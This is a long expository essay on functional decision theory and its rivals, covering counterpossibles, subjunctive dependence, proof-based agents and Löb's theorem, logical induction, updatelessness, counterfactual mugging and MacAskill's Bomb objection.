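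It isn't obvious that a rational agent can do that. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that such an agent can. According to some of these, it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. According to others, evaluating an act is different from evaluating a way of deliberating, and an act is rational if it comes from a beneficial way of deliberating. This second approach resembles the case for FDT, and a CDT supporter will reject both for the same reason.

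Under Meacham's *cohesive* decision theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do given her initial credences, whether or not she ever resolved to do it. This removes the 9:00 boundary, since it no longer matters when she learned to rewrite herself. But agents with different initial credences can still settle on different strategies, and so can agents who disagree about whether to rank strategies by their effects or by what they indicate. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses whole policies but compares them by their causal effects still pays the retro-blackmailer.

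When an agent would gain by binding itself, that doesn't always count against CDT in particular. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. She may eat any finite number, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Taking one more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so each slice is worth taking, and Eve takes them all and is expelled. She would do better if she could bind herself to stop.

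### FDT as a theory of commitment

In 2026 Elias Schmied proposed that supporters of FDT should stop calling it a decision theory. His series of posts *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that FDT's practical recommendations all follow from a mundane framework he calls *commitment theory*. Everyone agrees that it is useful to commit in advance to refusing blackmail or paying the driver. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He considers this close to a tautology. Working out exactly what the commitment covers is then a separate research subject, which would include much of the technical work on FDT and UDT.

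On this reading, a person at the cash machine can say that paying is irrational and pay anyway, because she is someone who keeps the commitment. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how we should make our future selves irrational. Parfit could have accepted this division, and so could a CDT supporter, who could still call two-boxing rational while expecting never to do it.

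Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent who makes the general commitment becomes son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT and does worse in races to commit first. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two apart. That is plausible, but it is less convincing for software, because someone may have an old copy of the code.

Other readers doubted that they could commit so firmly. One would hand over a few hundred dollars to honour a past commitment but would not burn to death for it, even though he recognised that this attitude leaves him worse off overall. Another thought that the commitment would cover only what a person learns after making it, in which case it would differ from UDT in some examples, such as counterfactual mugging. Schmied responds by leaving the commitment's content vague and filling it in later, but this makes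 it harder to check that the commitment matches FDT. Another critic did not want to give up the word "rational" while a more elegant account of rationality might still be found.

Schmied himself thinks the framing goes a long way but ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid metaphysics. He thinks the original supporters of FDT and UDT are much closer to the truth, and later in the series he argues that the metaphysical claims their view needs are true. If he is right about those claims, a CDT supporter who makes the general commitment has agreed to behave like an FDT agent without yet accepting FDT's account of why the behaviour is rational.

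## What counts as running the same decision procedure

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the forecast. Without that arrow, she would take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. So FDT can't be applied until someone specifies which processes depend on the function. Its supporters need to explain when this relation, called subjunctive dependence, holds and what else would differ if the function had a different output.

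### Supposing the impossible

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. Suppose an agent's function yields "one box". To evaluate two-boxing, she has to ask what would happen if the same function, with the same input, yielded "both boxes". This is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. A conditional whose "if" part is impossible in this way is called a *counterpossible*.

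Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT" (quoted in Kocurek, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*). In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that without such an account FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory. He considers the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he argues, either they are radically different in that world, or a contradiction is provable there and every statement is true. He imagines a world without atoms, which doesn't help an agent work out whether a box would be empty.

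We can describe smaller changes to arithmetic, but there are many of them, and the bare supposition doesn't favour one over the others. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several. Perhaps 1 + 6288 + 1047 still equals 7336, so the order and grouping of numbers now matter. Perhaps "1048" refers to some other number, and place value no longer works. Perhaps everything to the right of an equals sign is in base 16. Similarly, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing doesn't settle whether it would also use a different procedure to model the alternatives.

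Schwarz raised three more precise worries as a referee:

- Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars, and a round square.
- The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the supposition, and elementary arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Her credences then break the probability axioms. Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt to FDT, assumes that supposing something keeps credences coherent.
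- Suppose FDT in fact outputs one act for one problem and another act for a second problem. When the agent supposes a different output for the first, does the second stay fixed? If not, FDT might tell her to take one box because of what that would imply about smoking.

### Whether causal counterfactuals are any better off

Defenders of FDT often answer that CDT has the same trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible, because she supposes that her act changes while her decision function keeps its output. Schwarz denies this, saying that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine a situation in which your function also outputs one-boxing. He thinks that Lewis's, Skyrms's and Joyce's versions of CDT never appeal to anything impossible, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the 2026 critique of FDT,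 quotes him and adds that a CDT agent never has to imagine doing one act under initial conditions that determine another.

Readers of that critique made a broader version of the reply in June 2026. One agreed that nobody has a general method for constructing a graph of logical dependencies, but said that almost the same is true of causal graphs. Pearl explains causes in terms of interventions, and it is hard to say what an intervention is without already knowing what causes what. Another asked what makes a possible world the *closest* one in which the agent acts differently, since Lewis's account depends on there being such a world.

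These replies are fair as far as foundations go, but in practice the causal dependencies CDT uses are easier to establish than the counterpossible ones FDT needs. People can flip a switch a hundred times and watch the light, and statisticians have methods for recovering causal structure from data. Kocurek reports that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that nothing comparable exists for counterpossible dependencies. Two CDT agents with the same evidence will usually draw the same dependency graph, but there is much less reason to expect this of two FDT agents.

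### Two calculators

Subjunctive dependence also requires a fact about which physical processes compute the same function, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He describes a foreign calculator that behaves just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is nothing more to the matter than the two physical processes and how we interpret them. The same would hold for an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of the simulation and two-boxing under another.

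The defenders who answered in June 2026 agreed that the calculators count as the same, but for different reasons. One said that two programs are the same in the relevant sense if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. This test works only for programs slow enough that a shortcut is worth having, but for an agent who is still deciding, a shortcut to her own output is always worth having. Another relied on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, under which a process implements an algorithm only if its internal states match the algorithm's, step for step. On that account, the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

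These tests can disagree. Two programs that sort a list by different methods always give the same answer, so you can infer either one's output from the other's, but their internal steps do not correspond. If a predictor used an efficient program that worked quite differently from an agent's mind to predict her choice, she would depend on it by the first test but probably not by the second.

Both tests put some limit on relabelling. This is necessary because, with a single input and two possible outputs, a suitable relabelling always exists. Someone who already knew how a stranger's coin had landed could say that "heads" meant "one box" and claim that the coin had computed the agent's function. A match is informative only if the labels stay fixed while the inputs vary.

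MacAskill also worries that, on most accounts of computation, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different forecast. The defender who cited Chalmers replied that the economy would need to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain, and that if it did, he would accept that his choice slightly affects it. It still seemed to the critic that his own defection would make no difference to any such pattern. The defender's reply is enough for practical purposes, but it depends on an account of computation as strict as Chalmers's.

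### A predictor who judges by nationality

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice well without computing anything like her function. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent is from. It might instead know how she chose last time, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour. If predictions based on nationality are right 70% of the time, EDT values one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $301,000. On what MacAskill considers its most natural reading, FDT treats the link between nationality and choice as only a statistical correlation, like eye colour in Levinstein and Soares's example, and recommends taking both boxes. He adds that most ways of predicting people rely on such correlations, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

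Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters of FDT could accept that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts this and holds that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor does not model her decision process and one box when it does, and that FDT is right in both cases, whatever its original motivation. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. That is true of the argument that one-boxers end up rich, which relies only on the predictor's record, but less true of the argument from copies, which has always depended on shared reasoning.

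MacAskill then considers a series of cases that starts with no predictor and gradually introduces a more sophisticated one. In the first case, some physical condition, like the lesion, both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Next, an agent inspects the condition and puts in the money if it indicates a one-boxer. An FDT supporter will presumably now want to one-box, but it is unclear why it should matter that the influence passes through another agent, who might understand what it is doing only partly or not at all. Somewhere along the series, a tiny physical change has to switch FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

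Part of this worry goes away with some arithmetic. Let *r* be the probability that the forecast follows the agent's function, and let *q* be the probability that the box is full if it does not. Then:

- One box: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing is better when *r* is above 0.001. The advice switches there, but the two acts are equally good at that point, so the value of the recommended act does not jump. EDT has the same kind of threshold. If *q* is one half, the predictor's accuracy is (1 + *r*)/2, so *r* = 0.001 gives an accuracy of 0.5005, which is where EDT switches.

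The arithmetic helps an agent who is unsure whether the forecast follows her function. But MacAskill's series can be set up so that she knows every physical detail, and the only thing she can still be unsure about is whether the physical process counts as computing the function. Dependence itself must then come in degrees for *r* to change gradually along the series. Here FDT needs the measure of similarity that Levinstein and Soares conceded it lacks.

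### A predictor who reads a gene

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* bases a sharper objection on the difference between prediction methods. In its example, a gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, though neither causes the other in any way the agent can influence. The opaque box holds $3,000 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box holds $1,000. One predictor checks for the gene. A second simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and errs exactly when the agent's choice doesn't match the gene, so the two predictors always make the same forecast.

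According to the critique, FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator. Its author thinks this violates an obvious principle that an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which of two methods the predictor used if the methods always agree. Suppose both predictors send a signal, and whichever signal arrives first determines the contents. By this principle, the agent's choice shouldn't depend on which signal that was.

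Two defenders replied that the critique misapplies FDT, which recommends taking both boxes in both cases. If an agent has the gene, the simulator forecasts two-boxing whatever she does. If she takes both boxes, the forecast is correct. If she takes one, her choice doesn't match her gene, and the forecast is one of the simulator's mistakes. Her decision function therefore can't influence the forecast, so the "simulation" is really just a test for the gene. A third defender reached the same verdict by endorsing the principle itself.

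The first reply is correct about the case as written, but the critic can revise the case so that the two methods agree in every case that actually arises, while the simulator's forecast would have been different if the agent's function had yielded something else. FDT must then distinguish the two methods, and the race between the signals matters to it again. An FDT supporter can say that one forecast depends on her choice and the other does not, much as a CDT supporter distinguishes a cause from a symptom even when they always occur together. But the claim that the simulator's forecast would have been different is a counterpossible, a conditional with an impossible antecedent, so this answer is only as clear as the account of counterpossibles behind it.

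Not all supporters of logical decision theories have wanted to take both boxes against a gene reader. In an older forum discussion of a similar case, one of them pointed out that the gene must work by affecting which decision theory people use. If he has the gene for being his kind of agent, then what his kind of agent does determines whether it is the one-boxing gene or the two-boxing gene. He said he would take one box because he thought his choice controlled which gene it was, though he acknowledged problems with the proof-based reasoning behind this.

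### A twin who is only similar

Real people have no exact copies, so FDT's advice to them depends on partial similarity. The critique describes a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks much as the agent does. It accepts that the agent can have some credence that the twin will cooperate if the agent does, but questions what further fact could determine how far one algorithm "would" change with the other. This can't depend on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether the twins make similar jokes. Nor can it be the correlation between their choices, because FDT is supposed to ignore correlations that don't come from shared computation.

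Two people's choices can usually match without their running the same decision procedure. If each independently cooperates 95% of the time, their choices match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of occasions, yet neither's choice is evidence about the other's. Both EDT and FDT recommend defecting in this case. If both people cooperate more often when it is sunny in their home town, their choices will be correlated, but because of the weather rather than shared reasoning.

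In the June 2026 exchange, defenders handled partial similarity in ways that lead to different advice. One would estimate it, much as you might estimate how many voters in a district decide as you do. On his view, you should vote if you influence similar voters by at least some small amount, such as 0.02. He regarded the difficulty of finding the number as a fact about the world, not a flaw in the theory. Another used deduction, imagining himself as a program in a red room, playing against a twin in a blue room. The twin's code is in a programming language that reverses the meanings of capital and small letters. He assumed that his own program cooperates and worked out what follows. The computation stays valid when "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout, and translating between the two languages never changes what a program does, so he could prove that the twin cooperates too.

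The deductive method is much more exact, but it only works when a proof exists, and there is no proof that your sister will vote if you do. On a strict reading, the deductive agent should treat her as unconnected, while the estimating agent might give her considerable weight. With the earlier payoffs, any probability of dependence above 0.001 favours cooperation, so the estimating agent will cooperate with very many people.

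The critique also presents a paradox. Suppose someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects. You should then defect too. But if you defect, the two of you are running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate, and if you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. The author concedes that your algorithms can't be identical if you base your choice on your twin's, so he asks instead what you have most objective reason to do. The paradox arises only if a single matching choice makes two algorithms the same. If sameness depends on what the two would do across a range of inputs, your next act does not change it. A definition of sameness would also have to get right which choices count.

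### Kocurek's two repairs

Kocurek supports CDT, but he thinks the problem of counterpossibles is less serious than either side supposes. He first argues that FDT usually doesn't need them. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean the particular function she actually uses (the *de re* reading) or whichever function she uses (the *de dicto* reading). That particular function could not have had a different output, but she could have used a different function. Similarly, if the winning lottery number is 7, the winning number could have been even, although the number 7 could not have been. On the *de dicto* reading, then, "if my algorithm recommended two-boxing" describes an ordinary possibility. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

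Kocurek finds that FDT keeps its verdicts on the *de dicto* reading, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. He also thinks this reading suits most people better, because few of us know what our decision algorithm is. The two readings give the same results only for an agent who satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. She must be certain that she would still be using her actual function, whatever she supposes it to recommend. In his notation, δ is the function she actually uses, and δ̂ stands for whatever function she uses in a given possible situation:

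$$P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \hat\delta \text{ recommends } a)=P(\hat\delta=\delta \,\|\, \delta \text{ recommends } a)=1$$

The double bar means "on the supposition that". A person might meet this condition after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, but a program that can read its own source code might meet it easily. The repair is therefore weakest for such programs, and Kocurek notes that researchers developed FDT with them in mind.

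The *de dicto* reading has another drawback. If an agent had used a different algorithm, a predictor who studied her would have made a different forecast, and a copy made from her would have differed too. But a stranger on another continent who happens to reason just as she does would have been unaffected. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate with that stranger, just as they count calculators on opposite sides of the globe as linked. A *de dicto* FDT agent has no obvious reason to cooperate, and in this respect she resembles son-of-CDT.

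Kocurek's second argument applies to agents who can't avoid counterpossibles. He answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent credences by separating the logic an agent reasons with from the logic a theorist uses to describe her. Intuitionist mathematicians, for example, reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. A theorist can still describe such a mathematician's credences with an ordinary probability function, as long as he doesn't confuse her "or" and "not" with his own. Similarly, he can coherently describe an agent who supposes something she would express as "A and not A".

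This also suggests how she could learn which counterpossibles are true. To suppose that a sum had a different answer, she reinterprets some of its symbols and asks what holds under the new interpretation. Most of the items in *Contaminated Worlds Theory* can be read as such reinterpretations. The agent still has to choose among them, and Kocurek says only that context determines which ones are reasonable, so in a sense the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which dependencies to assume by seeing which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. But their designers would first have to decide whose winnings to count, and the theories disagree about that.

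Kocurek gives good reasons to think that counterpossible reasoning can be coherent, but he doesn't show, or claim to show, that it has the content FDT requires.

### Agents that reason from proofs

Another approach, used by the defender with the twin in the blue room, is to let the agent deduce what follows from each of her possible choices. This avoids vague talk of closest impossible worlds but has its own well-known difficulty, the *five-and-ten problem*.

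An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a program that searches for proofs of statements like "if I take the $10, I get $10" and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it first finds a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of the statement is true because the agent never takes the $10. The agent has made no logical mistake.

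A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that such a proof exists. Löb proved that if a suitable formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself. The agent can examine its own code and see that if it found a proof of the statement about the bills, it would take the $5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Whether the agent goes wrong depends on which proof it finds first. A programmer can block this proof by having the agent immediately perform any act that it proves it will not perform, since a sound system could then never prove that the agent will not perform a given act.

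Demski described a harder test in 2019, called *Troll Bridge*. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 to the agent and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge under the agent, which is worth −10, but only if the axioms of arithmetic that the agent reasons with are inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes that they are consistent, so the agent ought to cross. An agent that crosses only when it has proved that crossing pays better than staying will instead reason like this:

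1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have also proved that crossing leads to something better than 0. My axioms then give two different payoffs for the same act, so they are inconsistent.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

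The proof-based agent doesn't cross. The programmer's fix for the bills doesn't help, because an agent that crosses after proving that it won't has shown its axioms to be inconsistent. A CDT agent crosses, since crossing has no effect on arithmetic. An FDT agent would also cross if it were given a graph in which the consistency of arithmetic didn't depend on its function. The proof-based agent was supposed to work out such dependencies itself, but it gets this one wrong. This raises Schwarz's third worry again, about which mathematical facts should stay fixed when an agent supposes that it does something else.

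Perhaps an agent should use probabilities instead of proofs. MacAskill mentions the objection that no probability function could represent uncertainty about logical facts, because coherent probabilities require certainty about all of them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues partly answered this in 2016 with *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent who uses it can give a distant digit of pi a 50% chance of being even and be similarly uncertain about the output of her own function.

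Logical induction therefore gives her the probability that the box is full *given* that her function outputs "one box", but only until she works out what it will output. It doesn't tell her what *would* happen if the function output something she already knows it doesn't. Demski's case also has a version for agents that use logical induction. The agent sometimes tries acts at random to learn about them, and the troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses as one of these trials. If she expects to cross only as a trial, she expects crossing to go badly, so she never crosses on purpose and never discovers that a deliberate crossing would be safe.

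### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from June 2026, *pragmatic FDT*, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. It asks instead whether the agent can construct a useful correspondence between her decision process and something else in the world. She decides in four steps:

1. She finds the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility, which serve as a default.
2. She searches for likely correspondences between her own decision process and other processes.
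3. For each one, she finds the policy with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that choosing it also sets the other process. She weights this by the probability that the correspondence is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her choice as CDT says.
4. If the best result beats the default, she adopts it. If not, she does what CDT recommends.

The correspondence has an exact form. If *f* is the agent's function and *g* the other process, she needs a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

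$$g(\varphi(x))=\varphi(f(x))$$

for the inputs *x* that matter. The two calculators satisfy this, with a φ that leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the output. The relabelling can be partial. Against a copy, "we will both cooperate or both defect" is all the agent needs to know.

To find correspondences, the agent can use methods that programmers and scientists already use. Identical code on two machines behaves the same way unless a hardware fault or timing difference intervenes. Two negotiators from the same culture may correspond only in how they respond to a low offer. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can feed it varied inputs and try to make it diverge from her own. She can use randomised trials to check that a predictor isn't relying on something like a gene. Nobody has proposed a correspondence with the US economy that an agent could use.

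Pragmatic FDT one-boxes against a simulator, two-boxes against a gene reader, cooperates with a copy and smokes in the lesion problem. Its advice changes more than once across MacAskill's series of predictors. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by her nationality and one box if it runs a simulation of her. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real. The proposal also says that against a shrewd human with a good gut sense, she will usually take both boxes, and the human will predict this. That last verdict is hard to reconcile with the third step, because on Nozick's payoffs she should take one box if she thinks the probability that the human's forecast depends on her decision is above 0.001.

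The recommended methods can also disagree. In a randomised trial of a predictor, an experimenter would reprogram some agents at random and check whether the forecasts changed to match. A predictor that simulates the agent would pass this test, while one that reads the agent's genes would fail. The distant stranger who happens to reason like the agent would also fail, because reprogramming the agent doesn't affect the stranger, yet comparing their code would show a perfect match. Pragmatic FDT needs a rule for which test takes priority, and that rule will determine whether the agent cooperates with the stranger.

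Pragmatic FDT's author admits that it fails in some cases, such as when a predictor rewards the agent for choosing her second-best policy, or when a correspondence exists only if she can't find it. He also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find correspondences will legitimately make different choices. That is sensible for a decision procedure, but it leaves little for a criterion of rightness to determine. Two careful followers of pragmatic FDT could disagree about a case without either having made a mistake.

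### Agents that predict themselves

The remaining option is to use ordinary conditional probability throughout. The agent asks what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs a given act. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that this repair turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. If she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, she would think it less likely that she has the two-boxing gene, so she would take one box against the gene reader. For the same reason, she would give up smoking in the lesion problem.

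A supporter of FDT might count only what the agent would learn about other *algorithms*, which would exclude the lesion. The critique therefore changes the case so that the lesion itself is harmless, but an algorithm checks for it and damages the health and increases the cravings of anyone who has it. Learning that her own algorithm outputs "don't smoke" would give the agent evidence that this other algorithm isn't harming her, so the restricted theory again recommends not smoking.

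*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) builds a theory of learning on conditional probability. Standard models of a learning agent place it outside the world it predicts. The paper's agents predict their own future actions along with everything else they will observe, and revise their beliefs about both by Bayes' rule. Such an agent starts out uncertain about what program it is running, so its own choices are evidence about that program and about other agents who might be running something similar.

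In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-twin, the agent can consider one hypothesis in which the other player runs the same program and another in which he doesn't. If the agent's own cooperation is equally likely under both, choosing to cooperate doesn't change their probabilities. By the earlier calculation, it then cooperates if the first hypothesis has a probability above 0.001. The agent never has to suppose that a function has an output it lacks, because it is uncertain which function it is. Similarity needs no separate definition because it matters only through the agent's hypotheses and the evidence for them. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents of this kind can cooperate where agents that model themselves as separate from the world could not. Researchers on program equilibrium, the study of games between programs that can read each other's code, also obtain cooperation without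 a theory of counterpossibles.

Meulemans and colleagues connect their approach with EDT, and it shares EDT's consequences. An agent who is uncertain about her genes and regards her choice as evidence about them will take one box when facing the gene reader. Supporters of EDT can welcome this. A supporter of FDT who adopts the approach gets a clear basis for cooperating with near-twins, but has to give up the verdict on the smoking case that was supposed to make FDT better than EDT.

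## Should a choice ignore what the agent has already learned?

In several of the cases so far, the best plan includes an act that looks like a loss when the agent has to perform it, such as paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. CDT and EDT agents abandon the plan at that point because they compare acts using everything they have learned. An *updateless* agent follows the plan anyway. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best according to her prior, meaning the credences she had before any observations.

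Updateless agents still pay attention to what they see. A policy can include "take an umbrella if it is raining", and following it means looking out of the window. These agents are unusual only in that, when working out which policy is best, they still count possibilities that their observations have ruled out.

Usually this makes no difference, and the first version of UDT makes it easy to see why. In McAllister's notation, an agent who has received input *X* gives each possible output *Y* the value

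$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the world runs in way *E* if her algorithm answers *X* with *Y*. The sum includes worlds in which she never receives *X*. Ranking outputs by this sum can differ from ordinary updating only if someone in those worlds reacts to what she would do on receiving *X*. Otherwise, those worlds contribute the same amount whichever output she picks, so she can drop them from the comparison, and the rest of the sum ranks her outputs as updating would.

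Whether to update is a separate question from whether to use CDT or EDT. Dai gave UDT an evidential way of comparing options, while timeless decision theory and FDT use something closer to CDT's graphs. An agent could also choose a whole policy and count only its causal effects.

### Seeing the million

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can make two observations, a full box or an empty one, so she has four policies. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and fills the large box if it expects her to take only that box *on seeing it full*. The average payoffs are:

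| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the top row. When she sees the million, she leaves the $1,000 in the other box, although she knows she could have both. When she sees an empty box, she takes the $1,000, because this predictor ignores what she would do in that case. If the predictor instead filled the box only for people who would take one box whatever they saw, her best policy would include leaving the $1,000 and getting nothing when the box was empty.

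### Paying for a prize in another world

*Counterfactual mugging* is a purer test, because the agent who pays gets nothing in the world where she pays. A trustworthy predictor, called Omega on LessWrong, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent learns that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

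Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 if Omega predicts perfectly, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is still the better policy if Omega's prediction is correct with any probability above 0.505. After the toss, though, the agent knows she won't receive the $10,000.

cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, pictures the heads-universe and the tails-universe as having weights that stay the same forever. A UDT agent pays because her decision has consequences in both. One reader was puzzled by this, since the agent has *learned* which universe she is in. cousin_it replied that under UDT she doesn't even take notice of that fact. She adds up utility times weight across the two universes and sees that paying comes out ahead.

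CDT and EDT agents both refuse after the toss, but LessWrong notes that they differ about when they would commit to paying. An EDT agent would commit at any time before she learns how the coin landed, provided she regards her choice as strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega has scanned her, because later commitments can't affect what the scan contains. The timing matters in the same way for an agent who ranks policies by their causal effects. If she ranks them once the predictor has finished with her, she chooses like an ordinary CDT agent:

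| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, full box | Counterfactual mugging, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Policies ranked by their effects after the prediction | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Policies ranked by evidence from the prior | One box | One box | Pay |

Neither updatelessness nor evidential reasoning is enough to produce the bottom row without the other.

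### Bomb

The updateless agent gives up money in both of these cases, but in MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent dies. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. It is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but MacAskill argues that FDT agents take Left and burn to death.

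Let *D* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Agents whose policy is to take Left nearly always find it empty and pay nothing, but one in 10²⁴ burns, so the policy costs *D*/10²⁴ on average. Agents who take Right on seeing a bomb nearly always see one and pay $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless *D* is above $10²⁶, about a trillion years of the world's present economic output. Someone who prefers the policy of taking Right has to be willing to pay $100 to avoid a one-in-10²⁴ risk of burning to death.

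A commenter on MacAskill's essay who works with UDT noticed that this calculation depends on something the story leaves out, which is what the *simulation* sees. If it sees an empty Left box, the agent can do better with a third policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb:

| What the simulation sees in Left | Average cost of always taking Left | Average cost of taking Left only when it is empty |
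|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *D*/10²⁴ | $100/10²⁴ |
| A bomb | *D*/10²⁴ | About $100 |

On the first reading, UDT recommends Right to anyone who sees a bomb, so the objection no longer applies. The conflict remains only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb.

### The objection from certainty

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain which state she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks we need expected value only when we don't know what will happen. He says a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well for people who hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He considers FDT's recommendation in Bomb much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

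Schwarz reaches the same verdict in a case with lower stakes. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. FDT agents refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but he asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

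As in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends paying the $1 unless the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz can restore the conflict by making the blackmailer's mistakes rarer than that. His example then also concerns a very rare event, though it can be much more common than the predictor's mistake in Bomb.

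In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid gives a third case, which involves no improbable event. A near-perfect predictor creates only those people it expects to cut off their own legs. Everyone would rather live with legs than without, and rather live without legs than never exist. Heighn, who defends FDT, accepts that its followers would cut off their legs. He argues that an agent's decision procedure runs twice, once in her own head and once in the predictor's, and that a refusal in the predictor's head would have stopped her from being created. omnizoid replies that whatever she does now, the probability that she exists is 1.

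### Judging the whole policy

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of 10²⁴ to one in his favour and lost. Knowing afterwards that he lost doesn't make the gambler's bet irrational. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it. He calls this the problem's *construction* and scores agents from that starting point. Under Bomb's construction, agents who take Left almost never face a bomb. He could accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were never uncertain, but the predictor's error rate means that Bomb isn't such a case.

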